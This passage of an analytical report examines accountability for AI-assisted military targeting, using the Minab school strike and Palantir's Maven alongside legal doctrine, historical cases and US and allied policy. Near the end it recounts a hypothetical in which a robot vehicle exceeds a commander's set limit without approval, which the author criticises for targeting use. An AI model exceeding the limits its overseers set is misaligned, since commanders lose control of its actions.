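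The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, another possible check, did not review the Minab site. These teams map where civilians live and work and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was routine but not compulsory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one, though Straight Arrow News says officials later replaced a handful. Officials told Bloomberg that the teams did not review the site partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them.

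Ten people working for a day without sleep would have had about 14 minutes for each target on the list, which is not enough time to examine each one. They could have started weeks earlier and concentrated on sites next to homes and schools, but Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether they would have questioned this site.

### What part AI played in the strike

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry have described AI's role only in general terms. They told Bloomberg that the Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is not clear why the staff expected this.

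Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Palantir may be right about the contract, but it also has former senior officers working inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. If staff there widely believed that Maven checked for old data, somebody should have noticed and corrected them.

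Anything beyond this is inference. According to the Slovenian report, Bloomberg did not find that AI chose the school or ordered the attack. Planners wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy on the first day, and a staff working by hand from the same database could have picked the same building. A slower staff might have had time to look at the playground, or might have copied the old entry without checking it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

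Human analysts make similar mistakes without a system like Maven. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts had watched a car for hours and misidentified the driver. Those analysts had far more time than anyone reviewing 1,000 targets in a day. A good review takes time, but it also requires reviewers to look for evidence that they are wrong.

Since the Minab strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. War on the Rocks proposes an AI system that constantly challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Such tools could help a lot, because software can compare 1,000 records with recent pictures much faster than people can. But they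 also give staff a better reason to believe, as some at Central Command already did, that the system will catch old data, so an outdated record that the new function misses may get even less attention than before.

The reports by CNN and Bloomberg have different implications for who should answer for the strike. CNN's sources say commanders saw warnings and set them aside, which supports the view that commanders are exactly as responsible as before. Bloomberg's sources say some staff wrongly believed the software would warn them, which fits the view that people lose situational awareness but are still blamed. The cuts to the civilian-harm teams and the analyst's note that never reached the main database implicate people far from the final decision. All of these accounts could be true of different people in the same chain. The alerts were in the databases that feed the target list, and an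 officer who worked only in Maven may never have seen them.

The Pentagon's report could show which officers saw the alerts, but the public has not seen it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation in March and told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that a separate review of the intelligence had been late. By September, officials were saying that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

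## What a commander must know in law, and who has been punished in practice

Even if the Pentagon's report shows which officers saw the alerts before the Minab strike, lawyers will still have to work out what that knowledge means for each officer. A commander can be criminally liable for ordering an unlawful attack or for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, and a prosecutor has to prove different knowledge in each case. Armed forces can also discipline officers without proving a crime, though they have rarely done so after mistaken killings.

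### Ordering an attack and failing to control subordinates

Most charges over an AI-assisted strike would concern an attack that the commander personally approved. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person who orders a crime is responsible for it, as is the person who carries it out. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

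The word "will" makes this hard to prove. A commander who thinks a building may be full of civilians is aware of a risk, but does not know that the attack will kill them. Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excuses the accused if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so in Heller's example, a soldier who honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank has not committed a war crime.

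Article 28 covers superior responsibility and is easier to satisfy. Military commanders who failed to act are liable if they knew, or "should have known", that forces under their control were committing crimes or were about to. For civilian superiors, such as the head of an intelligence agency, the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them.

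Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, contains an older version of the rule. Under the ICRC's text of *Article 86* (1977), superiors answer for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen. An ICRC factsheet treats both this wording and "should have known" as forms of constructive knowledge, in which the law treats people as knowing what they ought to have known. Other lawyers think the second goes further.

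Suppose guards at a detention camp are killing prisoners. If a report in the commander's office mentions three unexplained deaths, the commander has information under Article 86, even though the report contains no accusation. In rulings collected by the Case Matrix Network, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted as sufficient information that alerted a superior to the need for further inquiries. But if the commander told the camp to stop sending reports, he or she may have no such information. The "should have known" standard could still cover this commander, since a competent one would have kept the reports coming.

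*Exploring justice in extreme cases* (2020), a Leiden University thesis, accepts that scholars are right to raise objections of principle to this standard. It allows courts to convict a person, on the basis of carelessness, of a grave crime that somebody else committed.

| Rule | What the commander must have known |
|---|---|
| Article 30, for an attack the commander orders | The facts that made the attack a crime, or that the harm would follow in the ordinary course of events |
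| Article 28, for military commanders | That subordinates were committing crimes or about to, or the commander should have known it |
| Article 28, for civilian superiors | The same, or the superior consciously disregarded clear information about it |
| Article 86 of Additional Protocol I | The same, or the superior had information that should have led to that conclusion |

Software makes it harder to say what information a commander "had". In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that the information only had to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. That test works for a report on a desk, but a targeting system may hold millions of records. Counting all of them would make commanders liable for facts that nobody could have found in time, but if only the contents of the screen counted, an armed force could protect its commanders by showing them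 less.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while the Americans retook the islands in 1944 and 1945. According to the charges, his troops killed more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province alone. An American military commission convicted him of failing to control them and sentenced him to death. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in *In re Yamashita* (1946). The majority held that a commander has a duty to take measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners.

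The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* (1948) quotes a dissenting judge, Wiley Rutledge, who pointed out that the military commission that tried Yamashita had not expressly found that he knew of the crimes. Another dissenter, Frank Murphy, objected that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and then charged him with "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". The majority replied that the military commission had considered these difficulties and still found that he had done too little. The Americans hanged Yamashita in February 1946.

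Murphy's objection resembles the complaint that AI leaves officers to take the blame for events they aren't aware of. But the enemy had cut Yamashita off from his troops, whereas an armed force chooses its own software. The force can hardly excuse its ignorance by pointing to that software, though Murphy's objection applies more strongly to an officer who had no say in the choice.

Seventy years later, the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba of murder, rape and pillaging by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic in 2002. The trial judges found that he had known of the crimes and sentenced him to 18 years. In *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority had concerns about the finding that he knew, but did not rule on it. They excluded many of the criminal acts because the charges had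 not properly covered them, and acquitted him of the rest because the trial judges had made errors in assessing the measures he took against the crimes.

The International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors by the trial judges, including taking too little account of the limits on a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country and blaming Bemba for the poor results of inquiries merely because he had started them. The majority held that commanders need not take every conceivable measure, and that judges must say specifically what the commander should have done. The two dissenters thought the majority had accepted Bemba's account uncritically, and noted that he could not point to any investigation he had tried and found impossible. One expert in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thinks the majority set the bar for commanders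 "quite low".

The two cases show a large change in what courts expect commanders to do and a smaller change in what courts expect them to know. The "should have known" standard is still demanding as written, but courts now look much more closely at what the commander could have done at the time.

This would help some commanders who use AI. Suppose a commander learns that an analyst has deliberately confirmed civilian targets. The commander orders an investigation and has the software changed so that two people must approve each target. If the change did not work, that would not prove that ordering it was unreasonable. The prosecutor would have to name a better measure, such as removing the analyst or suspending the system. A commander who could not alter the software could say so, but could probably still have stopped using it.

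### Doing everything feasible to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I contains the duty most relevant to a bad AI recommendation. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States has not joined this treaty or the Rome Statute, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

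Jean-François Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that armed forces verifying a target do not have to own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but must use the most effective means reasonably available to them. If there is doubt, they must get more information before attacking. If time has passed since they planned the attack, they must update their information in case the nature of the target has changed. Attackers can meet the duty to verify and still be wrong, because the law requires effort and good faith rather than certainty.

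During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces tried to kill Iraqi leaders by tracing their satellite phones, although someone else might have been carrying the phone. Quéguiner finds it hard to reconcile these strikes with the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets. Today's targeting software raises a similar problem when it identifies a suspect from phone records, so it also needs a check on who is holding the phone.

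He also accepts that commanders rarely know a target personally. They rely on intelligence services, which answer for unreliable information, while planners and commanders answer for bad decisions based on reliable information. With targeting software, the people responsible for the information would include whoever maintains the database and whoever decides what the summary displays.

Courts judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a report for Denmark's Centre for Military Studies, traces the idea to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic after the Second World War. The judges acquitted him on the charge of destroying property in northern Norway because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared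 to him. In the Galić case in 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal based its test for excessive civilian harm on a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her".

Trabucco and Larsen apply this test to decision support and argue that commanders cannot escape blame by saying that software recommended the target, because people still have to verify and authorise the target. If a system keeps producing errors, the commander must disregard it, even if a higher headquarters has ordered its use. A commander who has reasonable doubts about the system must stop using it at once.

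This is stricter than it may seem, because it could require an officer to abandon an expensive system in the middle of a war. But it depends on the officer having doubts, and an officer has less reason to doubt software whose weaknesses are hidden. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend giving commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. They also warn that an enemy could manipulate the data so that the software nominates civilian areas or friendly forces as targets.

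### What a confidence score tells a commander

No treaty rule specifies whether a commander must know a system's error rate, the age of its data or the conditions under which it was tested. The answer has to come from the duty to verify and the idea of reasonable use, which both depend on what the commander can find out before the attack.

The age of the data is the clearest case. The duty to update information, which Quéguiner describes, is hard to apply unless somebody knows how old the information is. A date is easy to display, so a commander could seldom argue that asking for it was not feasible, even with lorries about to leave. Getting a new picture might take hours, so whether that was feasible would depend on how urgent the attack was.

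A commander cannot make much use of a score without knowing the software's error rate. If the software is well calibrated, about 91 of every 100 buildings it scores at 91 per cent are weapons stores. If checks show that only 70 are, there are 21 more mistakes in every 100 than the score indicates. The commander needs to know roughly how often such nominations have been right, preferably for buildings of the same kind, but does not need to know the mathematics.

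No rule sets the percentage of certainty a commander needs before attacking. Quéguiner writes that a commander must be convinced that the target is military and may not attack on "mere suspicion". A human analyst who writes "weapons store" may also be only 91 per cent sure, but the words do not show that doubt. Software that shows the doubt as a number could make it harder for a commander to claim afterwards that there was no doubt.

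Commanders also need to know, in outline, how the system was tested. A short statement that engineers tested it on desert bases but never in towns would be more useful than a long technical report. As Perry World House points out, no dataset can capture every aspect of a battlefield, so even an honest test report leaves out situations the commander may face.

These requirements bind the commander only to the extent that someone has supplied the answers or could supply them in time. If nobody could, the commander may have acted reasonably, but the state may still have failed in its duty.

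### Whether software can help with proportionality

Even when the target is military, Article 57 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Armed forces already use software to estimate the harm, for instance from the size of the bomb and the number of people likely to be nearby. Lawyers disagree about whether software could also help weigh that harm against the military advantage.

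Some argue that a model could not weigh civilian lives against military advantage because the two have no common unit. A model could learn from a thousand past strikes, but it would learn only to predict what commanders approve, including any habit of valuing civilians too little. Each case may also depend on a fact absent from the earlier ones, such as a nearby water station that serves a hospital.

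The opposite view is that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but not that a human perform it, so software that did the analysis well would satisfy the rule. But Anna Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), reads the words "those who plan or decide" as assuming a human decision-maker. She also warns that software calculates probabilities rather than reasoning legally, and that users may start to reason the same way without noticing. For example, a system trained to spot threats from the way people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from its data, and an officer who already expects an attack may see no reason to question the result.

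For decision support, the wording of Article 57 matters less than what happens to the figures before a person weighs them. In the warehouse case, the estimate of two civilians assumed that the building was a weapons store. The software gave that a probability of 10 in 11. If an ordinary warehouse would have 30 people in it, the average expected number of civilians was

(10/11 × 2) + (1/11 × 30) ≈ 4.5

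Without the outdated entry, the probability was one in two, and the average was 16. This calculation does not settle proportionality, because attacking a purely civilian building is unlawful whatever the number. But it shows that a commander could weigh two lives properly and still be misled, because the software had treated an uncertain estimate about the building as fact.

Software could help by showing the commander both estimates, the assumptions behind each, and any people or services the estimates left out. The commander would still have to decide what a military advantage is worth in lives, and explain that decision.

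### The warehouse commander who was told and the one who did not ask

Suppose a staff officer tells the warehouse commander that the entry is six years old and that nobody has checked it since. This gives the commander a clear reason to doubt the score, and the civil affairs office is two floors away. But the lorries may leave within the hour, so the commander approves the strike without another call. On Quéguiner's reading, this would almost certainly breach the duty to verify, and a reasonable commander would have called the office first.

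A war crimes conviction would still be difficult. Without the old entry, the commander should have thought the building as likely to be an ordinary warehouse as a weapons store. That is awareness of a serious risk, but not knowledge that the building was civilian. Under Article 30, the ICC would probably have to acquit. A court that accepted recklessness could convict, although Cox disputes that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general. A military court could more easily treat the decision as dereliction of duty, the offence to which the captain of the *McCain* pleaded guilty.

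In the original case, nobody mentions the date and the commander doesn't ask. The honest mistake rules out intent, so the commander has not committed the crime of attacking civilians. The headquarters as a whole probably still failed to do everything feasible. It is less clear whether the commander personally fell short, because the summary listed what looked like separate checks by an analyst and a lawyer, which many reasonable officers would have trusted.

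How much blame a commander bears should depend on whether they knew that the software gave old target records full weight. A commander who had never heard of the problem has a much better excuse, and more of the blame belongs to whoever supplied the system without explaining it. That excuse has been weaker since Minab, because news reports around the world have described the harm outdated target records can cause.

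Superior responsibility still applies in neither version, because no subordinate has committed a crime.

A commander who ignored a warning and one who never received it could both avoid a war crimes conviction. The law also gives commanders some incentive not to ask questions. Courts in many countries reduce that incentive by treating people who suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew. This rule could apply to a commander who avoided asking out of fear of the answer, but not to one who never thought to ask.

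According to CNN's sources, some commanders in the Minab case were in the same position as the commander who was told. Even if the sources are right, the ICC could not ordinarily try those commanders, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory. Otherwise, the decision to prosecute rests mainly with the American military, which has dealt with such mistakes before.

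### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner. A Navy investigation led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty later compared the system's recordings with the crew's reports.

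The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a normal airline route and transmitting a civilian code. But in the operations room, a sailor reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. That code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. Others called out that the approaching aircraft was descending towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

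Kahn and colleagues describe the *Vincennes* case as a crew rejecting a system's correct identification. More exactly, the system held the facts that pointed to an airliner, and the crew had to draw the conclusion. They had the altitude figures but misread or misreported them, and the captain acted on what they told him. Galdorisi and Tangredi (2021) argue in *Algorithms of Armageddon* that tragedies have happened because military decision-makers lacked the right information at the right time. The captain of the *Vincennes* lacked accurate altitude information, although it was available aboard his ship.

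Fogarty's report found that Aegis had worked as designed. It suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data without realising it. The display may have contributed, because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and an operator had to compare successive altitude figures on a small readout. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show changes in altitude more clearly.

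The Pentagon disciplined nobody. Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his service as captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq and Kuwait misidentified friendly aircraft, and their crews did not correct the errors. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working.

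A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and had not taught them enough about spotting false alarms. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily compare their screen with the wider air picture. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

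On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American Navy pilot who was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala. The system had again misclassified an aircraft as a missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

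Patriot is closer to an autonomous weapon than targeting software is, since in its automatic mode it can fire unless somebody stops it. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position as a hurried analyst, with a definite label on the screen and no independent way to check it. No court-martial is publicly known in either case. The inquiries mostly blamed equipment, procedures and training, and individual commanders faced little public punishment.

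### How strictly armed forces hold commanders responsible

Later cases led to no criminal charges. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the military gave 16 people administrative penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his senior commanders' recommendation to punish nobody.

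In these cases, the Navy did not consistently apply the rule that a commander answers strictly for everything a unit does. The captain of the *McCain* was court-martialed and lost his career after ten of his sailors died in a collision, while Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes* kept his command after his ship killed 290 civilians. Rogers was accountable in part, because he had to explain his decision to an inquiry, but he faced almost none of the professional consequences that naval tradition leads people to expect.

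One reason to treat the cases differently is that Rogers believed his ship was under attack and had less than four minutes to decide, while the captain of the *McCain* had hours to prepare for a busy strait. Another is that armed forces fear commanders who expect punishment for firing by mistake will hesitate when an attack is real. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired at the aircraft, and the Navy removed and reprimanded its captain, Glenn Brindel. A captain in the Gulf the following year could reasonably have concluded that waiting too long was a greater risk to his career than firing too soon.

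A few well-known cases cannot show how armed forces treat most mistakes, and some discipline never becomes public. Still, these cases weaken Filler's view that AI leaves an effective system of responsibility intact. He may be right that commanders will be as accountable as before, but before AI they often faced few consequences for a mistaken killing. The cases also fit poorly with Elish's moral crumple zone, since the crews closest to the *Vincennes* and Patriot mistakes were not punished in place of the manufacturers. These precedents suggest that the officers who approved the Minab strike are more likely to face reprimands than criminal charges, even if investigators confirm that they saw the warnings.

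## Rules and procedures that assign checks to named people

Nobody in the warehouse headquarters had the job of asking how old the database entry was. The analyst, the lawyer and the commander could each have asked, but each could assume that somebody else had. An armed force can close a gap like this with a procedure that assigns the question to a named person, who then has both the information and the responsibility for it. National policies on military AI mostly make people responsible for what AI does without specifying who must check what.

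### How far the national policies go

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not clearly define "appropriate", but some of its other requirements are more exact. The controls must make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take, and the relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

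The directive does not cover software that only recommends. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring much decision support under the directive. The Pentagon's ethical principles, adopted in 2020, are worded to cover all its AI. They make staff responsible for how they use it and call for data sources that people can audit. An audit of the data sources could have turned up the warehouse entry, but the principles do not name anyone to do one.

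The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares the American wording with that of US allies. Britain's Joint Service Publication 936 of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight". NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility. Australia's policy of March 2026 requires military AI to be lawful, follow a set of values and have proportionate controls. An officer cannot tell from any of these phrases whether thirty seconds is long enough to review a target.

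Britain comes closest to assigning checks to named people, because JSP 936 has defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. An officer in that post can insist that the software be tested with outdated records before it arrives. That test may be more useful than any hurried check later, but the officer will not be in the headquarters when the software produces a recommendation.

### American revisions in 2026

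In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum holds commanders accountable mainly for protecting privacy and civil liberties, and it does not set out how they should check a target.

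According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would explicitly extend the directive to AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including software for choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The Senate committee's more detailed version would require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central register of failures and near misses, as Liang reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

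Neither version is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm briefing from mid-November, reports that the House passed its bill by four votes in July, while the Senate has not taken up its own since a procedural vote failed that month. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and a new Congress has to start again.

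Part of the Senate text comes from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June. The bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the context in which the system is working, intervene in its use of force and make sure that it complies with the law. This definition is better than most because it makes awareness a condition of responsibility. Under it, an officer who signed an approval without being able to understand it would not have ultimate responsibility, and the Pentagon would have failed in its duty by putting the officer in that position. However, the design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the Pentagon considerable discretion.

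The bill would also require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions. As Filler argues, such logs can make it easier to hold a commander to account, but the bill doesn't list what the screen displayed, which is an important omission. Saving a picture of the screen at the moment of approval would take almost no resources, and it would show investigators whether the warehouse commander could have seen the date of the old entry.

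Another of Kelly's provisions would require staff to report every case in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. Armed forces could then count the errors that reviewers caught, a figure they need to work out what share of errors gets through.

### Ninety seconds with a partner's model

The Cove describes an Australian officer in a coalition operation who receives a strike recommendation at 2.47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. A partner country supplied the model, and that country's intelligence staff, whom the officer has never met, watched the target for sixteen hours. The officer has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the Australian legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice.

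With no standard procedure to follow, the officer asks the lawyer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, makes up a question to the partner's intelligence staff to verify the target, and authorises the strike. The strike goes as planned, but the officer thinks about it for six months. The Cove says the officer was lucky to improvise the right process, and proposes five procedures that units could try so that the next officer does not have to improvise.

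The only procedure time it gives is the lawyer's thirty seconds. The other times in this table are rough assumptions for a well-practised crew.

| Procedure | What the commander learns from it | Time before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reads out the recommendation, score, model and data source, and the commander acknowledges each | Which system gave the advice and what kind of data it used | 15 seconds |
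| Staff flag suspect data | That the origin is unknown, that a partner supplied it, or that the model has recently changed | 5 seconds |
| The legal officer asks five set questions | Whether the target is lawful on evidence other than the AI's | 30 seconds |
| A second officer must also authorise strikes above a set threshold | Whether another person sees a problem | 30 seconds |
| The unit reviews the strike afterwards | Nothing in time for this strike, but possibly a fault that would affect the next | None |

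These steps take 80 of the 90 seconds if done one after another, which leaves the commander ten seconds to think. There might no longer be time to call the partner's intelligence staff, who knew the target best. A unit could save time by having the second officer and the lawyer listen to the read-out, and by deciding before the shift which country's rules apply. If there still isn't time for the checks, the commander can refuse, as The Cove reminds its readers in its last line.

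The warehouse case is a harder test of these procedures because the recommendation was wrong. The commander would have learned from the read-out that the software had used imagery and a database, but not that the database entry was six years old. The flag would not have helped either, because the headquarters knew where the entry came from, no partner had supplied it, and the model had not changed. A unit that adopted the flag would have to add a category for old data.

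The second authoriser might never have seen the nomination. The Cove suggests requiring a second authorisation above thresholds such as expected harm to civilians, but the low estimate of two civilians came from the same outdated entry as the target. One bad record could therefore produce the wrong target and also keep the nomination below the threshold for a second check. Sending the second officer a random sample of nominations below the threshold would at least give them a chance of finding such cases.

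The best idea in the five procedures is the lawyer's first question, which is whether the target is lawful based on verification the unit holds "independent of the AI". In the warehouse case, the answer was no. The last question, what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds, gives people a chance to raise a doubt that nobody has had time to mention. CSET's warning about unfamiliar conditions suggests also asking whether engineers ever tested the system in a place like the one where the unit is operating.

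The Cove's flag would require more documentation and trigger a review, but it would not stop a strike. The commanders who reportedly set aside alerts before the Minab strike could still have done so under this procedure, but each would have had to sign for the decision. The review afterwards would also record which model a unit had used. The U.S. military could not establish this for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

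### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

Lawyers can review a system long before anyone has to make a rapid decision with it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Australia's policy repeats this duty. The United States is not a party to the protocol but conducts its own legal reviews of weapons.

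Whether the duty covers decision support depends on the words "means or method". Software that proposes targets can change how an armed force chooses what to attack, which is a natural meaning of a method of warfare, even though it is hard to call the software a weapon when it does not injure anyone. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make legal reviews of decision support mandatory on this basis. A sensible rule would exclude software that schedules lorry repairs and include anything that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm. One review of the warehouse software could have found the problem with old entries for every headquarters at once.

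A review covers the system as it was when reviewed, but suppliers may update an AI model every few months. The Cove therefore proposes repeating the review whenever the model behind a decision support system is updated, retrained or replaced. Directive 3000.09 already requires new approval for autonomous weapons whose algorithms differ substantially from the approved version. Kelly's bill would require retesting such weapons after any significant software update.

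An update can lower a system's overall error rate while raising it in the conditions a commander faces. Suppose engineers test a model on 900 buildings in the desert and 100 in towns, and it gets 5 per cent of each group wrong, or 50 in all. The new version gets 2 per cent wrong in the desert and 20 per cent wrong in towns, or 38 in all. The supplier can truthfully report fewer errors, but a commander fighting in a town now gets four times as many. If the commander learned from experience how far to trust the old version, that experience is now misleading.

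A full legal review after every update would be slow, and armed forces would be tempted to delay useful corrections to avoid it. It would be more practical to run the same test cases on every version, report the results separately for each type of place and target, and send the system back to the lawyers if the results for any group get noticeably worse. The Pentagon has taken a looser approach to counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a service may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. But people may need to repeat the tests to find out whether a change has done so.

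A military can also lose an AI supplier during a war. Liang reports that on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and on 27 February the government moved to end its federal contracts. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes this as an attempt to stop every federal agency from using Claude. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and Claude was reportedly part of the Maven targeting system. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied Anthropic an emergency stay in a related case.

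No public evidence shows that anyone replaced the model in Maven during the strikes, or that the dispute caused a mistake. But for about six weeks, officers could not be sure which model would generate their recommendations the following month. A replacement would have had different weaknesses, which the staff would have had to learn during a war.

The June memorandum addresses part of this problem by requiring contracts, or other means, to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It does not cover changes that the government itself orders, and an official in Washington may approve an update without anyone telling the commander. The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which may lead to more sudden replacements of models.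 The Cove's read-out includes the model's name, so it would at least alert a commander to a replacement.

### Meaningful human command

All these procedures assume that a person looks at each recommendation. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that this will not work as machines become more autonomous. They want to replace meaningful human control, which they think leads to micromanagement, with a standard based on how many Western armies already treat junior officers. Under their standard, the commander would set the mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates, which could include machines, would decide how to carry it out.

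In their example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital during a battle. It offers the commander three routes, and she chooses the one that balances speed and concealment. She orders it to favour concealment, to report if the enemy is more likely to detect it than she has allowed, and to consult her if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to see, it slows down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent, so it only informs her. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for permission, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and she approves when she hears about it later.

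This division suits a rescue, because waiting could kill the soldier. In an attack, a system that loses contact should wait instead. If a weapon cannot keep within the commander's intentions, Directive 3000.09 requires it to stop the engagement or get further instructions before continuing. Hepworth and colleagues treat the vehicle's decision to exceed its limit as a sign of competence, but a targeting system that did the same could kill people the commander had meant to protect.

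The idea is still useful for decision support if the limits are firm. Before an operation, a commander could order that the software not nominate any building whose record is more than a year old or that is within 200 metres of a school, unless a named officer has looked at a new picture of it. The software can apply that rule consistently to 1,000 targets. The commander would then use their awareness of the situation mostly to choose good limits, with days to think about them. Either limit would have held back the Minab nomination if somebody had put the school on the map. No commander can foresee every fault, though, so people would still have to look at individual targets.

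Hepworth and colleagues also claim that responsibility never disappears, because human decisions always lead to a machine's deployment. That is true, but it does not show that any of the people who made those decisions knew enough to deserve the blame. The paper cites a more practical recommendation from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which grew out of the international REAIM summits. The commission wants people to consider the commander's intent throughout a system's life, so that it is clear who answers for each use.

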